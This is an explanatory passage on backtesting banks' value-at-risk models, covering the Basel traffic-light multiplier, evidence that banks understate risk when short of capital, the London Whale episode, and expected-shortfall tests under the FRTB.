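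Some clusters of exceptions have little to do with the general state of the markets. Risk.net's *UBS logs three VAR breaches on legacy Credit Suisse positions* reports that UBS had three exceptions in one quarter on positions it inherited when it took over Credit Suisse. UBS attributed them partly to market volatility, but it was also getting rid of these positions, and larger-than-expected valuation adjustments contributed to an exception.

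The US tariffs of April 2025 brought another cluster of exceptions at several US banks, including JPMorganChase. *JP Morgan’s VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1* reports that two of the bank's earlier exceptions came in the first quarter of that year, when its VaR was at its highest in three years. A high VaR therefore did not mean that the model had adjusted enough to market conditions.

Barclays had five exceptions in 2025. A Risk.net summary published alongside *Nine US banks could be caught by Fed’s revised market risk rule* says one in November kept the bank in the amber zone. Five is the lowest count in that zone, and an accurate model can produce that many by chance. JPMorganChase had no exceptions in the second quarter of 2026.

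### When VaR and the multiplier rise together

A rule is procyclical if it amplifies booms and slumps. Capital requirements based on VaR tend to do this, because they are lowest in calm markets, when banks are most willing to take risks, and rise after prices have begun to fall. The backtest adds to the effect because most exceptions occur in turbulent markets.

The example bank has an average ten-day VaR of $7.6 million and needs $22.8 million of capital with a multiplier of 3.00. If turbulence raises its average VaR by half, to $11.4 million, the requirement rises to $34.2 million. If the turbulence also causes ten exceptions, the multiplier rises to 4.00 and the bank needs $45.6 million, twice the original amount. Half of that increase comes from the higher multiplier.

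The bank may have just lost money, and raising new capital in a crisis is difficult. It can instead reduce its capital requirement by selling positions. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further, causing new losses and perhaps new exceptions.

Another objection is double counting. The multiplier is meant to compensate for a VaR that is too low. Once a bank's model includes the new market data, its VaR may no longer be too low, but the exceptions stay in the count for 250 trading days. A bank that had ten exceptions in March 2020 could still have had the maximum multiplier the following February, however accurate its model had become.

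This was not the main problem in 2007 and 2008, because VaR adjusted so slowly. At the three better banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study, average VaR in the crisis was only 40% to 70% of what it should have been. Even raising the multiplier from 3.00 to the maximum of 4.00 would have brought their capital to only 53% to 93% of what a correct VaR would have required with no penalty. At the two worse banks, it would have brought capital to 40% of that level at most.

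The evidence for a vicious circle of selling is also weaker than the argument suggests. O'Brien and Szerszen discuss theories in which banks' VaR figures jump together in a crisis and force them all to sell. They found that VaR at different banks did move closely together in the crisis, but it rose over months, and they doubted that such a slow change could strongly affect markets. They also cite Adrian and Shin (2014), who found that VaR at large financial institutions follows market volatility with a delay and argued that this does make banks' risk-taking procyclical.

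Exceptions can raise the capital requirement faster than VaR does. UBS had 16 exceptions in one quarter of 2007, while the US banks' VaR barely moved at first. But the effect on a whole bank is limited, as it was at JPMorganChase. Market risk made up about 10% of UBS's risk-weighted assets in March 2009, so raising that part by a third would increase the total by only about 3%. Trading desks would be under more pressure to sell if the bank passed the whole increase on to them.

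### The relief of 2020

In the spring of 2020, supervisors decided not to let the penalty take full effect. They wanted to keep banks trading in disorderly markets, but they went about it in different ways:

| Authority | Relief | Did the exceptions still count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve | Excluded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March 2020 | No |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority | Let banks reduce their separate capital for risks not in VaR, to offset the increase | Yes |
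| European Central Bank | Temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that supervisors set themselves | Yes |
| EU legislators | Let supervisors exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 if the model was not at fault | Not if the supervisor excluded them |

The American and British terms come from Zanders. The Federal Reserve's exclusion covered only 16 trading days. The European Central Bank announced its relief on 16 April 2020 and said it would review the decision after six months. The EU made its change in June 2020 by amending the Capital Requirements Regulation.

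The argument for relief is that a bank should not face a higher capital requirement because of bad luck. No model based on past prices could have predicted that governments would close much of the world economy within a few weeks, so exceptions in March 2020 are weak evidence of whether a bank built its model well. The Basel Committee had recognised in 1996 that unexpected market moves could excuse exceptions. The argument is even stronger for the stressed VaR charge, which the multiplier also raises.

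Risk managers made a similar complaint after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* reported that market-risk managers at European banks with large Russian derivatives positions felt unjustly treated when their banks faced exceptions and higher capital requirements. Zanders notes that regulators did not exclude exceptions from this later turbulence. Relief thus depended on whether supervisors thought a crisis was serious enough, which a bank could not know when it chose its model.

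The argument against relief is that it suspends the test when models are failing it. Banks have so few exceptions in calm markets that most of the evidence against a model comes from crises. If supervisors had excluded August to October 1998 for the six US banks, only two exceptions in 3,255 trading days would have remained. The models would have looked extremely cautious, even though their VaR had hardly responded when markets became turbulent.

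A shared shock does not affect all banks equally. In the financial crisis, exception rates at the five banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied ranged from 2.7% to 10%, and two Canadian banks had one exception each while Bank of Montreal had 26. Some of these differences came from the banks' positions, but some probably came from their models. A supervisor that excludes every exception in a given period, as the Federal Reserve did, treats a bank with one exception the same as a bank with ten.

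The British and European Central Bank approaches avoid this because the supervisor keeps the exceptions in the count and reduces the capital requirement elsewhere. The EU amendment rightly has the supervisor consider whether the model was at fault, but in a crisis the supervisor may have to decide within weeks and largely from the bank's own explanation. The drawback of the British approach is that it reduces the capital banks hold for risks their VaR models leave out.

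## How the rule changes the models banks choose

A bank can report a low VaR and hold less capital today, or report a high one and avoid penalties later. The figure depends on how the bank builds its model, so the rule affects which model the bank chooses, as well as checking the model's results.

### What a low figure saves

The example bank has a true ten-day VaR of $7.6 million. Suppose it reports the same fraction of the true figure for years, keeps its positions unchanged, and has daily results that follow a normal distribution. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of each exception count, and the 1996 schedule gives the average multiplier:

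| Reported share of true VaR | Average exceptions a year | Average multiplier | Average required capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120% | 0.7 | 3.00 | $27.4 million |
| 100% | 2.5 | 3.05 | $23.2 million |
| 90% | 4.5 | 3.26 | $22.3 million |
| 80% | 7.8 | 3.67 | $22.3 million |
| 75% | 10.1 | 3.85 | $21.9 million |
| 50% | 31 | 4.00 | $15.2 million |

A bank that reports its VaR 20% too low reduces its capital requirement by only about 4% on average, because the penalty, a higher multiplier, offsets most of the reduction. But none of the understatements in the table raises the requirement above what accurate reporting would give, and large ones lower it substantially because the multiplier cannot exceed 4.00.

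Fat tails make understating value-at-risk more profitable. Under the fat-tailed distribution used earlier to check the schedule, a bank that reports a figure 20% too low has only five exceptions a year and reduces its capital requirement by about 13%. To remove that gain, the schedule's increases would have to be nearly three times as large, which would raise the maximum multiplier to almost six. Banks with accurate models would then also face increases nearly three times as large when they had too many exceptions by chance.

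The saving also comes before the penalty. A bank that starts with a clean record and reports 80% of its true VaR takes about 160 trading days, on average, to reach five exceptions, and until then it saves the full 20%. A bank that is short of capital this quarter but expects to have more next year may accept the later penalty to get the saving now.

The multiplier also applies to the stressed VaR charge. At JPMorganChase in June 2026, VaR accounted for about 31% of the two charges combined and stressed VaR for 69%. With that mix, a bank that understated only its VaR by 20% would need about 13% more capital on average, again assuming normally distributed results. Choosing a calm data period therefore no longer saves capital, because it lowers VaR but not stressed VaR. A bank that lowers both figures by 20% by leaving out a risk factor still needs 4% less capital.

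### What economists' models predict

*Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models* (Lucas, 2001) treats backtesting as a remedy for moral hazard, the temptation to take advantage of someone who can't see what one is doing. The paper assumes that a bank dislikes holding required capital because it could use the money elsewhere. The bank chooses the model that gives it the best outcome over its planning horizon, even if that model's VaR is above or below the true one. The reported VaR determines the bank's capital requirement, and a simplified version of the Basel schedule sets the penalty for exceptions in its trading results.

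A longer horizon should make the bank care more about penalties, and fatter tails change how many exceptions a given understatement causes. *Testing backtesting* (Lucas, 1998), an earlier version of the study, varied both. Banks generally still had a strong incentive to use models that understate VaR, and supervisors would have to set penalties substantially higher to bring reported VaR closer to true VaR.

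Cuoco and Liu reached a much more favourable conclusion, finding that the capital requirements can be very effective both at limiting risk and at getting the institution to reveal it. In their model, the institution chooses its investments as well as the VaR it reports, and revises both over time. Reporting a low VaR reduces the capital it needs, which lets it take larger positions. But larger positions make a loss beyond the reported VaR more likely, and too many such losses raise the cost of holding risky positions later. The institution weighs these effects when it chooses what to hold and what to report.

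The results probably disagree in part because Cuoco and Liu's institution can change its investments. The bank in the table above has fixed positions, so it can lower its capital requirement only by misreporting its VaR. Cuoco and Liu's institution can also take less risk and honestly report a lower VaR, and after several exceptions it can cut its positions to avoid more. Real banks can also cut their positions, but a bank that has just suffered large losses may find it expensive to sell, which makes it more like the bank in the table.

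Later theoretical papers study how the regulator should respond. *Market Risks, Internal Models, and Optimal Regulation* models the same trade-off between capital now and penalties later, and derives conditions that a rule must meet for banks to report their risk without distortion. In *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), the regulator chooses the capital requirement and the penalty together. It makes sense to set them together because a bank gains more from understating its VaR when each dollar of VaR requires more capital. In 1996 the Committee instead fixed the base multiplier at three and worked out the increases from the coverage each exception count implied, so its calculation did not guarantee that honest reporting would cost banks the least.

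### Banks that were short of capital

Outsiders see a bank's reported VaR but not its true VaR, so it is hard for them to tell whether the bank is understating its risk. Begley and colleagues used exceptions to look for understatement indirectly. If a bank takes more risk and reports it honestly, its VaR rises, but it should still have an exception on 1% of days. A bank that has more exceptions when it is short of capital may therefore be understating its risk.

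The researchers collected VaR figures and exception counts from the public filings of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. Accurate models would have averaged 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

They first sorted each bank's quarters by its equity at the start, relative to that bank's own average. Banks in the lowest group averaged 1.17 exceptions in the quarter that followed, compared with 0.15 for those in the highest. The chance of at least one exception was 29% in the lowest group and 11% in the highest.

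Their regression then controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as modelling skill, for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, and for size, profitability and market volatility. A one-standard-deviation fall in the log of the equity-to-assets ratio was associated with 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to underreporting risk by about 20%. The estimate is plausible because, under a normal distribution, VaR must be 18% too low for exceptions to rise from 0.63 to 1.80 a quarter.

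However, a fall of one standard deviation is large. It would take a bank from the sample's average equity of 6.3% of assets to about 3.9%. Few large banks lose that much of their equity in normal times.

The amounts at stake were significant for some banks. In 2008, the estimated capital charge based on VaR averaged $1.67 billion, or 4.1% of the banks' main regulatory capital, and reached as much as 13.3%. Understating VaR by 20% would have cut the average bank's required capital by about $330 million. The effect of low equity was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, and nearly twice as strong after a bank's share price fell by at least 5%, when raising new equity is less attractive. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

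### The jump at the yellow zone

A weak bank might understate its risk because its model is poor. To separate this from deliberate understatement, the researchers compared banks on either side of the boundary between green and yellow. They reasoned that a bank about to enter the yellow zone already bears much of the burden of extra scrutiny, so it has less reason to be cautious than a bank that expects to stay green. The quality of banks' models should not jump at the same boundary, so a jump in understatement there would suggest that it is deliberate.

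The researchers counted each bank's exceptions over three quarters and assumed it would have about one more in the fourth. Banks with up to three exceptions therefore expected to stay in the green zone, and those with four to eight expected to be in the yellow zone. In the next quarter, the first group averaged 0.28 exceptions and the second 2.38. Among banks closer to the boundary, those with two or three exceptions averaged 0.50 and those with four to seven averaged 2.48. Low equity also had a stronger effect in the second group. The researchers found no meaningful results when they moved the boundary to other counts.

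This test is less convincing than it first appears, partly because only 24 observations were in the yellow group. Exceptions also tend to cluster, so a bank with several recent exceptions would probably have more even if it reported as honestly as it could. And a bank with exactly four has an unusually strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would raise its multiplier by 0.40. If its model is accurate, it has a 53% chance of having no more exceptions that quarter.

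Begley and colleagues also tried to rule out outdated models as the explanation. In separate tests, they excluded data from 2007, when volatility first jumped, and controlled for each bank's exceptions in the previous quarter. They also excluded the quarter of Lehman's collapse, and controlled for the mix of risks in the trading book and for how sensitive each bank's shares were to mortgage securities. The effect held in all of these tests, and 70% of the banks showed the same pattern when examined separately.

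But when the researchers left out the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, and kept their controls for bank and quarter, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a period when the same bad investments could both reduce a bank's equity and expose a gap in its model. The controls make it less likely that such investments explain the result, but can't rule it out.

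The most direct evidence of how a bank might understate its risk comes from its reported VaR. Banks normally report a higher VaR after a volatile year, but their VaR responded less to past volatility when their equity was low. This would be consistent with banks choosing volatility assumptions that lower their VaR. The result is only weakly significant (p = 0.08), and the researchers had no access to the banks' models.

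### The London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 provide a rare view of a bank changing its model. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely the market thinks companies are to repay their debts. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who traded the portfolio in London, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. According to the 2013 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. It eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

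In January 2012 the unit was exceeding its VaR limit. At the end of that month, the bank introduced a new model that cut the unit's reported VaR by about half. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* gives the figures that investors later saw:

| Unit's VaR | First quarter of 2011 | First quarter of 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | $60 million | $67 million |
| Old model | $60 million | $129 million |

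Under the new model, the unit's risk appeared to have risen slightly in a year, whereas under the old one it had more than doubled. Both models gave the same figure for 2011, so investors could not tell from the year-on-year comparison that the model had changed. GlobalCapital reports that the bank did not mention the change when it announced its results on 13 April, and that it restated the figure only after the size of the loss became clear.

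The bank's investigation found a spreadsheet error in the new model. A formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made volatility look too low. The error may have been accidental, but the unit was over its limit and had reason to welcome a lower figure. The investigation also found that the bank's model reviewers had required only limited backtesting before approving the model.

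A backtest of the unit alone could have exposed the problem fairly quickly. The published figures were 95% VaR, which losses should exceed on about three days a quarter if the model is accurate. If the old figure was right and daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed a VaR half as large on about 13 days a quarter. But supervisors counted only the days when the whole bank's losses exceeded its VaR, and results from other businesses could offset the unit's losses. US banks did not have to report on separate parts of their portfolios until 2013.

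The traders also affected the reported losses against which VaR was compared. They valued the derivatives too favourably in early 2012, and the bank later cut its first-quarter profit by $459 million to correct the valuations. When reported losses are too low, a VaR that is also too low can produce few exceptions. Some later losses far exceeded the VaR. The Senate subcommittee put the loss on 10 April at about $400 million, six times the unit's new VaR, but a backtest would have counted it as one exception.

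### Losses beyond the 99% point

A bank can also take a large risk without any error in its VaR. Suppose it sells options that lose $100 million on 0.5% of days and earn a small premium on all the others. It loses money on fewer than one day in a hundred, so its one-day 99% VaR is zero. If it sold twice as many options, it could lose $200 million, but its VaR would still be zero.

The bank averages 1.25 of these losses a year, half the number of exceptions an accurate 99% model would normally have. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each count:

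| Losses of $100 million in 250 days | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 28.6% |
| 1 | 35.9% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 3 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 5 or more | 0.9% |

The bank leaves the green zone in about one year in 110. It could lose $400 million in a year and still have the same multiplier as a bank that lost nothing. If it collects $0.6 million a day in premiums, it earns about $150 million a year before losses and makes a profit in nearly two years out of three.

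Adding the options to the example bank's shares and euros would raise an accurate one-day VaR only slightly, from $2.4 million to about $2.7 million, assuming normally distributed results on the shares and euros and ignoring the option premiums. The capital rule scales VaR to ten days and multiplies it by three, so the bank would need about $2.4 million more capital for a position that can lose $100 million overnight. The bank would still average 2.5 exceptions a year, but half of them would be losses of about $100 million.

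Multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten to estimate ten-day VaR makes this worse. If the bank keeps the same option positions open, the chance of at least one large loss in ten days is 4.9%, so a ten-day 99% VaR calculated directly would be close to $100 million. The scaled estimate is zero because the one-day VaR is zero.

Historical simulation might eventually reflect the risk, but mostly after the losses have happened. With 250 days of data, the third-worst result is a $100 million loss only if the sample already contains at least three such losses, which happens about 13% of the time. Stress tests and expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond the cut-off, are better defences. A bank can end up with such a position without intending to exploit the rule, because options like these look profitable and safe in most years.

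### Why a bank may report too much

The incentives described so far all favour reporting a low VaR, yet in calm years banks have mostly reported a VaR that was too high. The higher multiplier can't explain this, because in the earlier table, reporting 120% of true VaR raises the example bank's average capital requirement by $4.2 million while avoiding penalties that average only $0.4 million.

The bank must therefore be avoiding something else, such as the extra scrutiny that comes with the yellow zone. Begley and colleagues suggest that this scrutiny and the jump in the multiplier at five exceptions may help explain why banks were excessively cautious before the crisis.

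Suppose each extra dollar of required capital costs the example bank ten cents a year. Overstating its value-at-risk by 20% then costs about $420,000 a year and reduces its chance of leaving the green zone from 10.8% to almost nothing. This is worthwhile if the bank would pay more than about $3.9 million to avoid a year outside the green zone, which is a lot for such a small portfolio. But if the bank already holds far more capital than it needs, a higher requirement may cost it almost nothing, so it has little reason to risk even a modest embarrassment by reporting an accurate figure.

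The same bank may thus overstate its risk while it has plenty of capital and understate it after heavy losses. This makes VaR hard for outsiders to use. If two banks each report a ten-day VaR of $7.6 million, but the first is reporting 120% of its true figure and the second 80%, their true VaRs are $6.3 million and $9.5 million. The second bank has 50% more risk than the first. Its exceptions would reveal this over time, but an investor looking at this quarter's report couldn't tell the two banks apart.

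Comparing a bank's current figures with its past ones is no more reliable. A bank with a very cautious model can double its risk without an unusual number of exceptions, and a bank that removes excess caution from its model can report falling VaR while its positions grow. Supervisors would have trouble objecting to the removal of excess caution, because they want banks to make overcautious models more accurate.

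### The case for an imperfect penalty

Without the penalty, a bank that under-reported its risk by 20% would save the full 20%. With the penalty, it saves only 4% if its results are normally distributed. If they have fat tails, the penalty still removes about a third of the saving. Supervisors can apply the penalty without showing that the bank intended to mislead, which they could rarely prove.

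Pure judgement also worked poorly at JPMorgan in 2012. The Senate subcommittee criticised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised JPMorgan's main bank, for failing to investigate the unit's repeated breaches of its risk limits or challenge the new model. A count of exceptions gives the supervisor a reason to intervene without having to win an argument with the bank's specialists about volatility assumptions.

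However, the penalty is small compared with what trading can earn. Global Trading reports that US banks had record trading revenues in the quarter of 2025 that raised JPMorganChase's multiplier. The increase required $326 million of extra capital, which would cost the bank about $33 million a year at the same ten cents on the dollar. That is unlikely to change how the largest bank in the country trades.

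Begley and colleagues suggest that supervisors compare each bank's exceptions with the average at other banks in the same quarter, which would help show whether the bank's model or the market was to blame. This seems sensible, although it would excuse a fault that all banks shared. They also suggest raising the penalty as capital becomes scarcer, for the bank and for the banking system, because banks are then most tempted to understate their risk. Supervisors did the opposite in March 2020, when they softened the penalty to keep banks trading. A penalty that rose in a crisis would do more to discourage understatement, but it would also demand more capital from banks when they could least afford it.

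## Expected shortfall, trading-desk tests and the rule in 2026

The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital against trading losses. The Basel Committee responded by redesigning its market-risk rules in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which it adopted in January 2016 and revised in January 2019. Under the new rules, a bank's capital requirement depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on its worst days, instead of VaR. Supervisors also approve models one trading desk at a time. But banks still backtest VaR, so the supervisor checks a different measure from the one that sets the requirement.

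### From a cut-off to an average

The Basel version of expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, or 6.25 days out of 250. The example bank's five largest losses were $3.3 million, $2.9 million, $2.4 million, $2.2 million and $2.0 million. If the next two were $1.9 million and $1.8 million, the bank would add the six largest losses and a quarter of the seventh, which gives $15.15 million, and divide by 6.25. Its expected shortfall would be $2.4 million, the same as its 99% VaR. If it had lost $33 million on the worst day instead of $3.3 million, its VaR would still be $2.4 million, but its expected shortfall would be $7.2 million.

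The two measures also nearly agree for a normal distribution, where 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34, so changing the measure makes little difference to a bank with ordinary risks. With the fat-tailed distribution used earlier to check the multipliers, expected shortfall is about 7% higher than VaR. For the bank whose options lose $100 million on 0.5% of days, VaR is zero and expected shortfall is $20 million, ignoring the premiums. If the bank sells twice as many options, its expected shortfall doubles.

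Expected shortfall also treats diversification more sensibly than VaR, because a bank's expected shortfall can never exceed the sum of its desks' figures. Suppose two desks sell unrelated options, each of which loses $100 million on 0.6% of days. Each desk's 99% VaR is zero, but together they have a loss on about 1.2% of days, so the bank's VaR is $100 million. At the 97.5% level, each desk's expected shortfall is $24 million and the bank's is $48 million.

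### Why banks still count exceptions

A count of exceptions doesn't depend on the distribution of a bank's gains and losses, so the supervisor can use the same binomial table for every bank. A test of expected shortfall must also account for the size of the losses. Loss sizes vary from one portfolio to another, and there are only about six relevant days a year, so one very large loss can determine the result.

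The expected shortfall that sets capital also shouldn't be compared with daily results, because the bank calculates it for a past period of stress and for the time it would need to sell or hedge its positions. A direct backtest would need a separate one-day figure based on current markets. The VaR backtest already checks the bank's positions, data and pricing on that basis, so it can catch many of the faults that would also distort expected shortfall. It would miss a model that has the right number of exceptions but badly underestimates their size.

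Since 1 January 2026, EU supervisors have had to check whether banks with internal models backtest expected shortfall directly, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. They must also check how a bank justifies its choice of test and whether the method is sound.

### The elicitability objection

While the Basel Committee was working on the new rules, some critics doubted that expected shortfall could be backtested. Their doubts concerned a property called elicitability. A quantity is elicitable if a supervisor can penalize each forecast of it, based on the day's outcome, in such a way that a bank minimizes its average penalty by reporting the quantity truthfully.

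VaR has this property. The supervisor can charge the bank 1 cent for every dollar by which its 99% VaR exceeds the day's loss, and 99 cents for every dollar by which the loss exceeds VaR. If the bank raises its VaR by a dollar, it pays 1 cent more on ordinary days and 99 cents less on days with an exception. These effects balance when exceptions occur on 1% of days, so the bank's average charge is lowest when it reports its true VaR.

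Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that no such rule exists for expected shortfall alone. Suppose an elicitable quantity has the same value for two portfolios, and each day, after the bank makes its forecast, a coin toss decides which one it holds. The bank's expected score for this mixture is the average of its expected scores for the two portfolios. Reporting the shared value minimises both, so it also minimises the average and must be the true value for the mixture as well.

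Expected shortfall doesn't meet this condition. If one portfolio loses $2.4 million on 5% of days and the other loses $4.8 million on 1.25% of days, with no losses otherwise, both have an expected shortfall of $2.4 million. The coin-toss portfolio loses $4.8 million on 0.625% of days and $2.4 million on 2.5% of days. Its worst 2.5% of days include all of the larger losses and three-quarters of the smaller ones, so its expected shortfall is $3.0 million. A scoring rule that rewarded the correct answer for each portfolio separately would therefore reward the false answer of $2.4 million for the coin-toss portfolio.

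Because of this result, a supervisor can't rank two banks' models fairly by scoring their expected shortfall forecasts alone. Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, replied that this matters for choosing between models, whereas a backtest checks whether one model's forecasts are consistent with what happened. They were right about the distinction, and the traffic-light rule also works without scoring forecasts, since it counts exceptions and doesn't use the scoring rule that exists for VaR.

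### Two banks with the same count

Acerbi and Székely proposed three tests. The simplest to apply uses the losses that exceeded the 97.5% VaR. With Lₜ for the loss on day t and ESₜ for that day's forecast of expected shortfall, the statistic for 250 days is

Z = 1 − (1 / 6.25) × Σ (Lₜ / ESₜ)

where the sum includes only the days on which the loss exceeded VaR. An accurate model averages 6.25 such days, and the losses on them average 1 times expected shortfall, so Z averages zero. It becomes negative if the losses are too frequent or too large. For a wide range of distributions, an accurate model has a Z below about −0.7 in only 5% of years.

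Suppose two banks both report a 97.5% VaR of $2.0 million, a 99% VaR of $2.4 million and an expected shortfall of $2.4 million every day. If their models are accurate, each bank should expect tail losses of about $15 million a year (6.25 days × $2.4 million).

| | Bank A | Bank B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses above 97.5% VaR ($ million) | 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.5, 2.6, 2.9 | 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 4.0, 6.5, 10.0 |
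| Exceptions at 97.5% | 6 | 6 |
| Exceptions at 99% | 3 | 3 |
| Total of these losses ($ million) | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| Z | 0.03 | −0.80 |

Each bank has three exceptions at the 99% level, so both are in the green zone. Bank B fails the expected shortfall test because its losses were nearly twice the expected total. But this result depends heavily on one day. Without that day's $10 million loss, Bank B's Z would be −0.13.

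The test can also miss a very large loss. A bank with a single loss of $25 million and no other exceptions would have a Z of −0.67 and pass, although it lost more than ten times its expected shortfall in a day. The absence of smaller losses offsets the large one. Another of Acerbi and Székely's tests uses only the average size of the losses beyond VaR, and this bank would do very badly on it.

Z is modestly better than counting exceptions when a model understates all losses by the same percentage. If results are normally distributed and a bank reports figures 20% too low, Z would fall below −0.7 in nearly 90% of years. A count at the 99% level, with a cut-off of six exceptions and a similar false-alarm rate, would detect the understatement in about 80%. Much of the difference comes from using the 97.5% level, which produces more exceptions. Z helps more in cases such as Bank B, where the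 count looks normal.

### Scoring and betting on both figures

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2016), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, found a way around the objection. A scoring rule can reward the truth about expected shortfall if the bank reports VaR as well. If v is the reported 97.5% VaR, e is the reported expected shortfall and L is the day's loss, one such score is

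S = [v + max(L − v, 0) / 0.025] / e + ln(e)

The average of the part in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest average is the true expected shortfall. When v is correct, the whole score is lowest on average when e equals the true expected shortfall. The bank therefore gets its lowest average score by reporting both figures truthfully.

Bank B's six losses exceeded its VaR by $15 million in total. Over 250 days, the part in brackets averages 2.0 + 15 / 6.25 = 4.4, so the score is 4.4 / 2.4 + ln(2.4), or 2.71. A rival model with the same VaR and an expected shortfall of $4.4 million would have had a better score of 2.48. For Bank A, the part in brackets averages 2.4, which equals the expected shortfall the bank reported.

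The researchers suggested comparing a bank's model with a standard one chosen by the supervisor. The bank would be in the green zone if its model scored significantly better, in the red zone if it scored significantly worse, and in the yellow zone if the difference could be due to chance. Under the 1996 rule, a bank stays green until evidence builds up against its model, but here it would need evidence that its model is better than the standard one. With only a year of data, many banks would probably remain yellow. A green result would also show only that the bank's model beat the standard one, which might itself be poor.

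Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, use both figures in a test that a supervisor can check every day. It works like the gambler described earlier, who bets against the model and rejects it on turning $1 into $20. The payoff for each dollar bet is now

max(L − v, 0) / [0.025 × (e − v)]

If both forecasts are accurate, the average payoff is $1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the reported expected shortfall is too low, the average payoff is above $1 whatever VaR the bank reports, so the bank can't hide the understatement by adjusting its VaR.

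Suppose the gambler stakes 1% of the money each day and loses the stake if there is no exception. A loss of $2.5 million pays 50 times the stake and increases the money by 49%, while a loss of $10 million pays 800 times the stake and increases the money almost ninefold. If each bank has its sixth exception on day 225, the gambler will by then have about $0.77 from betting against Bank A and $25 from betting against Bank B, enough to reject Bank B's model. The test needs no table of critical values for different loss distributions, but its result depends on the stake. With half the stake, the gambler wouldn't have reached $20 by day 225.

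### Exceptions on a single desk

The new rules address the size of losses only indirectly, by testing each desk's VaR at two levels. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in the latest 12 months, the bank must use the standardised approach for all the desk's positions. The bank counts exceptions in the same way as for the bank-wide test.

Both limits are very lenient, at 4.8 times the average number of exceptions for an accurate model (2.5 and 6.25). If days are independent, an accurate desk model would have more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in about two years out of a million. A model that actually covers only 97% of days would exceed 12 in about 4% of years, and one that covers 95% would do so in 48%.

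Some leniency is justified because a large bank has many desks. If each desk lost its model at five exceptions, where the bank-wide yellow zone begins, a bank with 40 accurate desk models would lose about four of them a year by chance. Losing a model is also a harsher consequence than a higher multiplier, because the desk's whole capital calculation changes.

But the lenient limit makes the test slow. Again assuming normally distributed results, a desk that reports half its true VaR has an exception at the 99% level on about 12% of days, so it takes about five months to reach 13 exceptions. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which halved its reported VaR at the end of January 2012, would probably have reached the limit only after the bank disclosed the losses in May.

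A bank must nominate the desks for which it wants to use a model and explain its choices in writing. According to the Basel Committee, it may not leave a desk out because the standardised approach would require less capital, and a desk that it leaves out can't use a model for at least a year. If less than 10% of the bank's market-risk capital comes from desks that qualify for models, the whole bank loses permission to use models.

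### The P&L attribution test

A desk must also pass the P&L attribution test, which doesn't depend on waiting for large losses. To save time, risk models often use fewer risk factors and simpler formulas than the pricing systems traders use to value their positions. The test checks whether these simplifications matter. For each of the latest 250 days, the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss with the risk model and compares it with hypothetical P&L, which comes from the pricing systems.

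The test uses two measures to compare the daily results from the bank's pricing systems with those from its risk model. For the Spearman correlation, the bank ranks the 250 days from worst to best under each system and measures how closely the rankings agree. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares how often results of each size occur, regardless of which days they fall on. For every amount, the bank finds the share of days on which each system gives that result or a lower one, and the distance is the largest gap between the two shares. If the pricing systems show a loss of at least $1 million on 40 days and the risk model shows one on only 12, the gap at that amount is 28 / 250, or 0.112.

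The Basel Committee combines the two measures in another set of traffic lights:

| Zone | Correlation | Distance | Result for the desk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | Keeps its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Keeps its model with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | Must use the standardised approach |

Neither measure would be enough alone. A risk model that recorded exactly half of every gain and loss would have a correlation of 1, because it would rank the days perfectly. But for normally distributed results, its distance would be about 0.16, well into the red zone. A model could also produce the right mix of gains and losses on the wrong days, which would give a small distance and a poor correlation.

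But smaller errors can pass. A model that recorded only 75% of every gain and loss would have a distance of about 0.07 and would usually be rated green. Its VaR would be 25% too low, producing an average of about ten exceptions a year at the 99% level, so the desk would also pass its backtest in roughly four years out of five. If the fault affected the whole bank, the bank-wide count would usually be well into the amber zone or in the red, so the old test can still catch errors that the desk-level tests miss.

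The test can also fail a desk whose model is adequate, especially if the desk hedges well. Suppose a desk holds bonds and offsetting futures, so its daily result typically varies by only $0.3 million. If small differences in data and timing add an unrelated $0.3 million of variation to the risk model's P&L, the correlation falls to about 0.69, which puts the desk in the red zone. If the desk were unhedged and its daily result typically varied by $5 million, the same differences would leave the correlation above 0.99.

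The Basel Committee lets banks align the market data in the two systems if the data differ because of providers or the time of day. Banks may not remove the remaining noise from running two separate systems. According to *Basel to scrap automatic fails for P&L test* (Risk.net), banks argued that an earlier, harsher version of the test would force many desks off their models, and regulators responded by proposing the amber zone for near misses.

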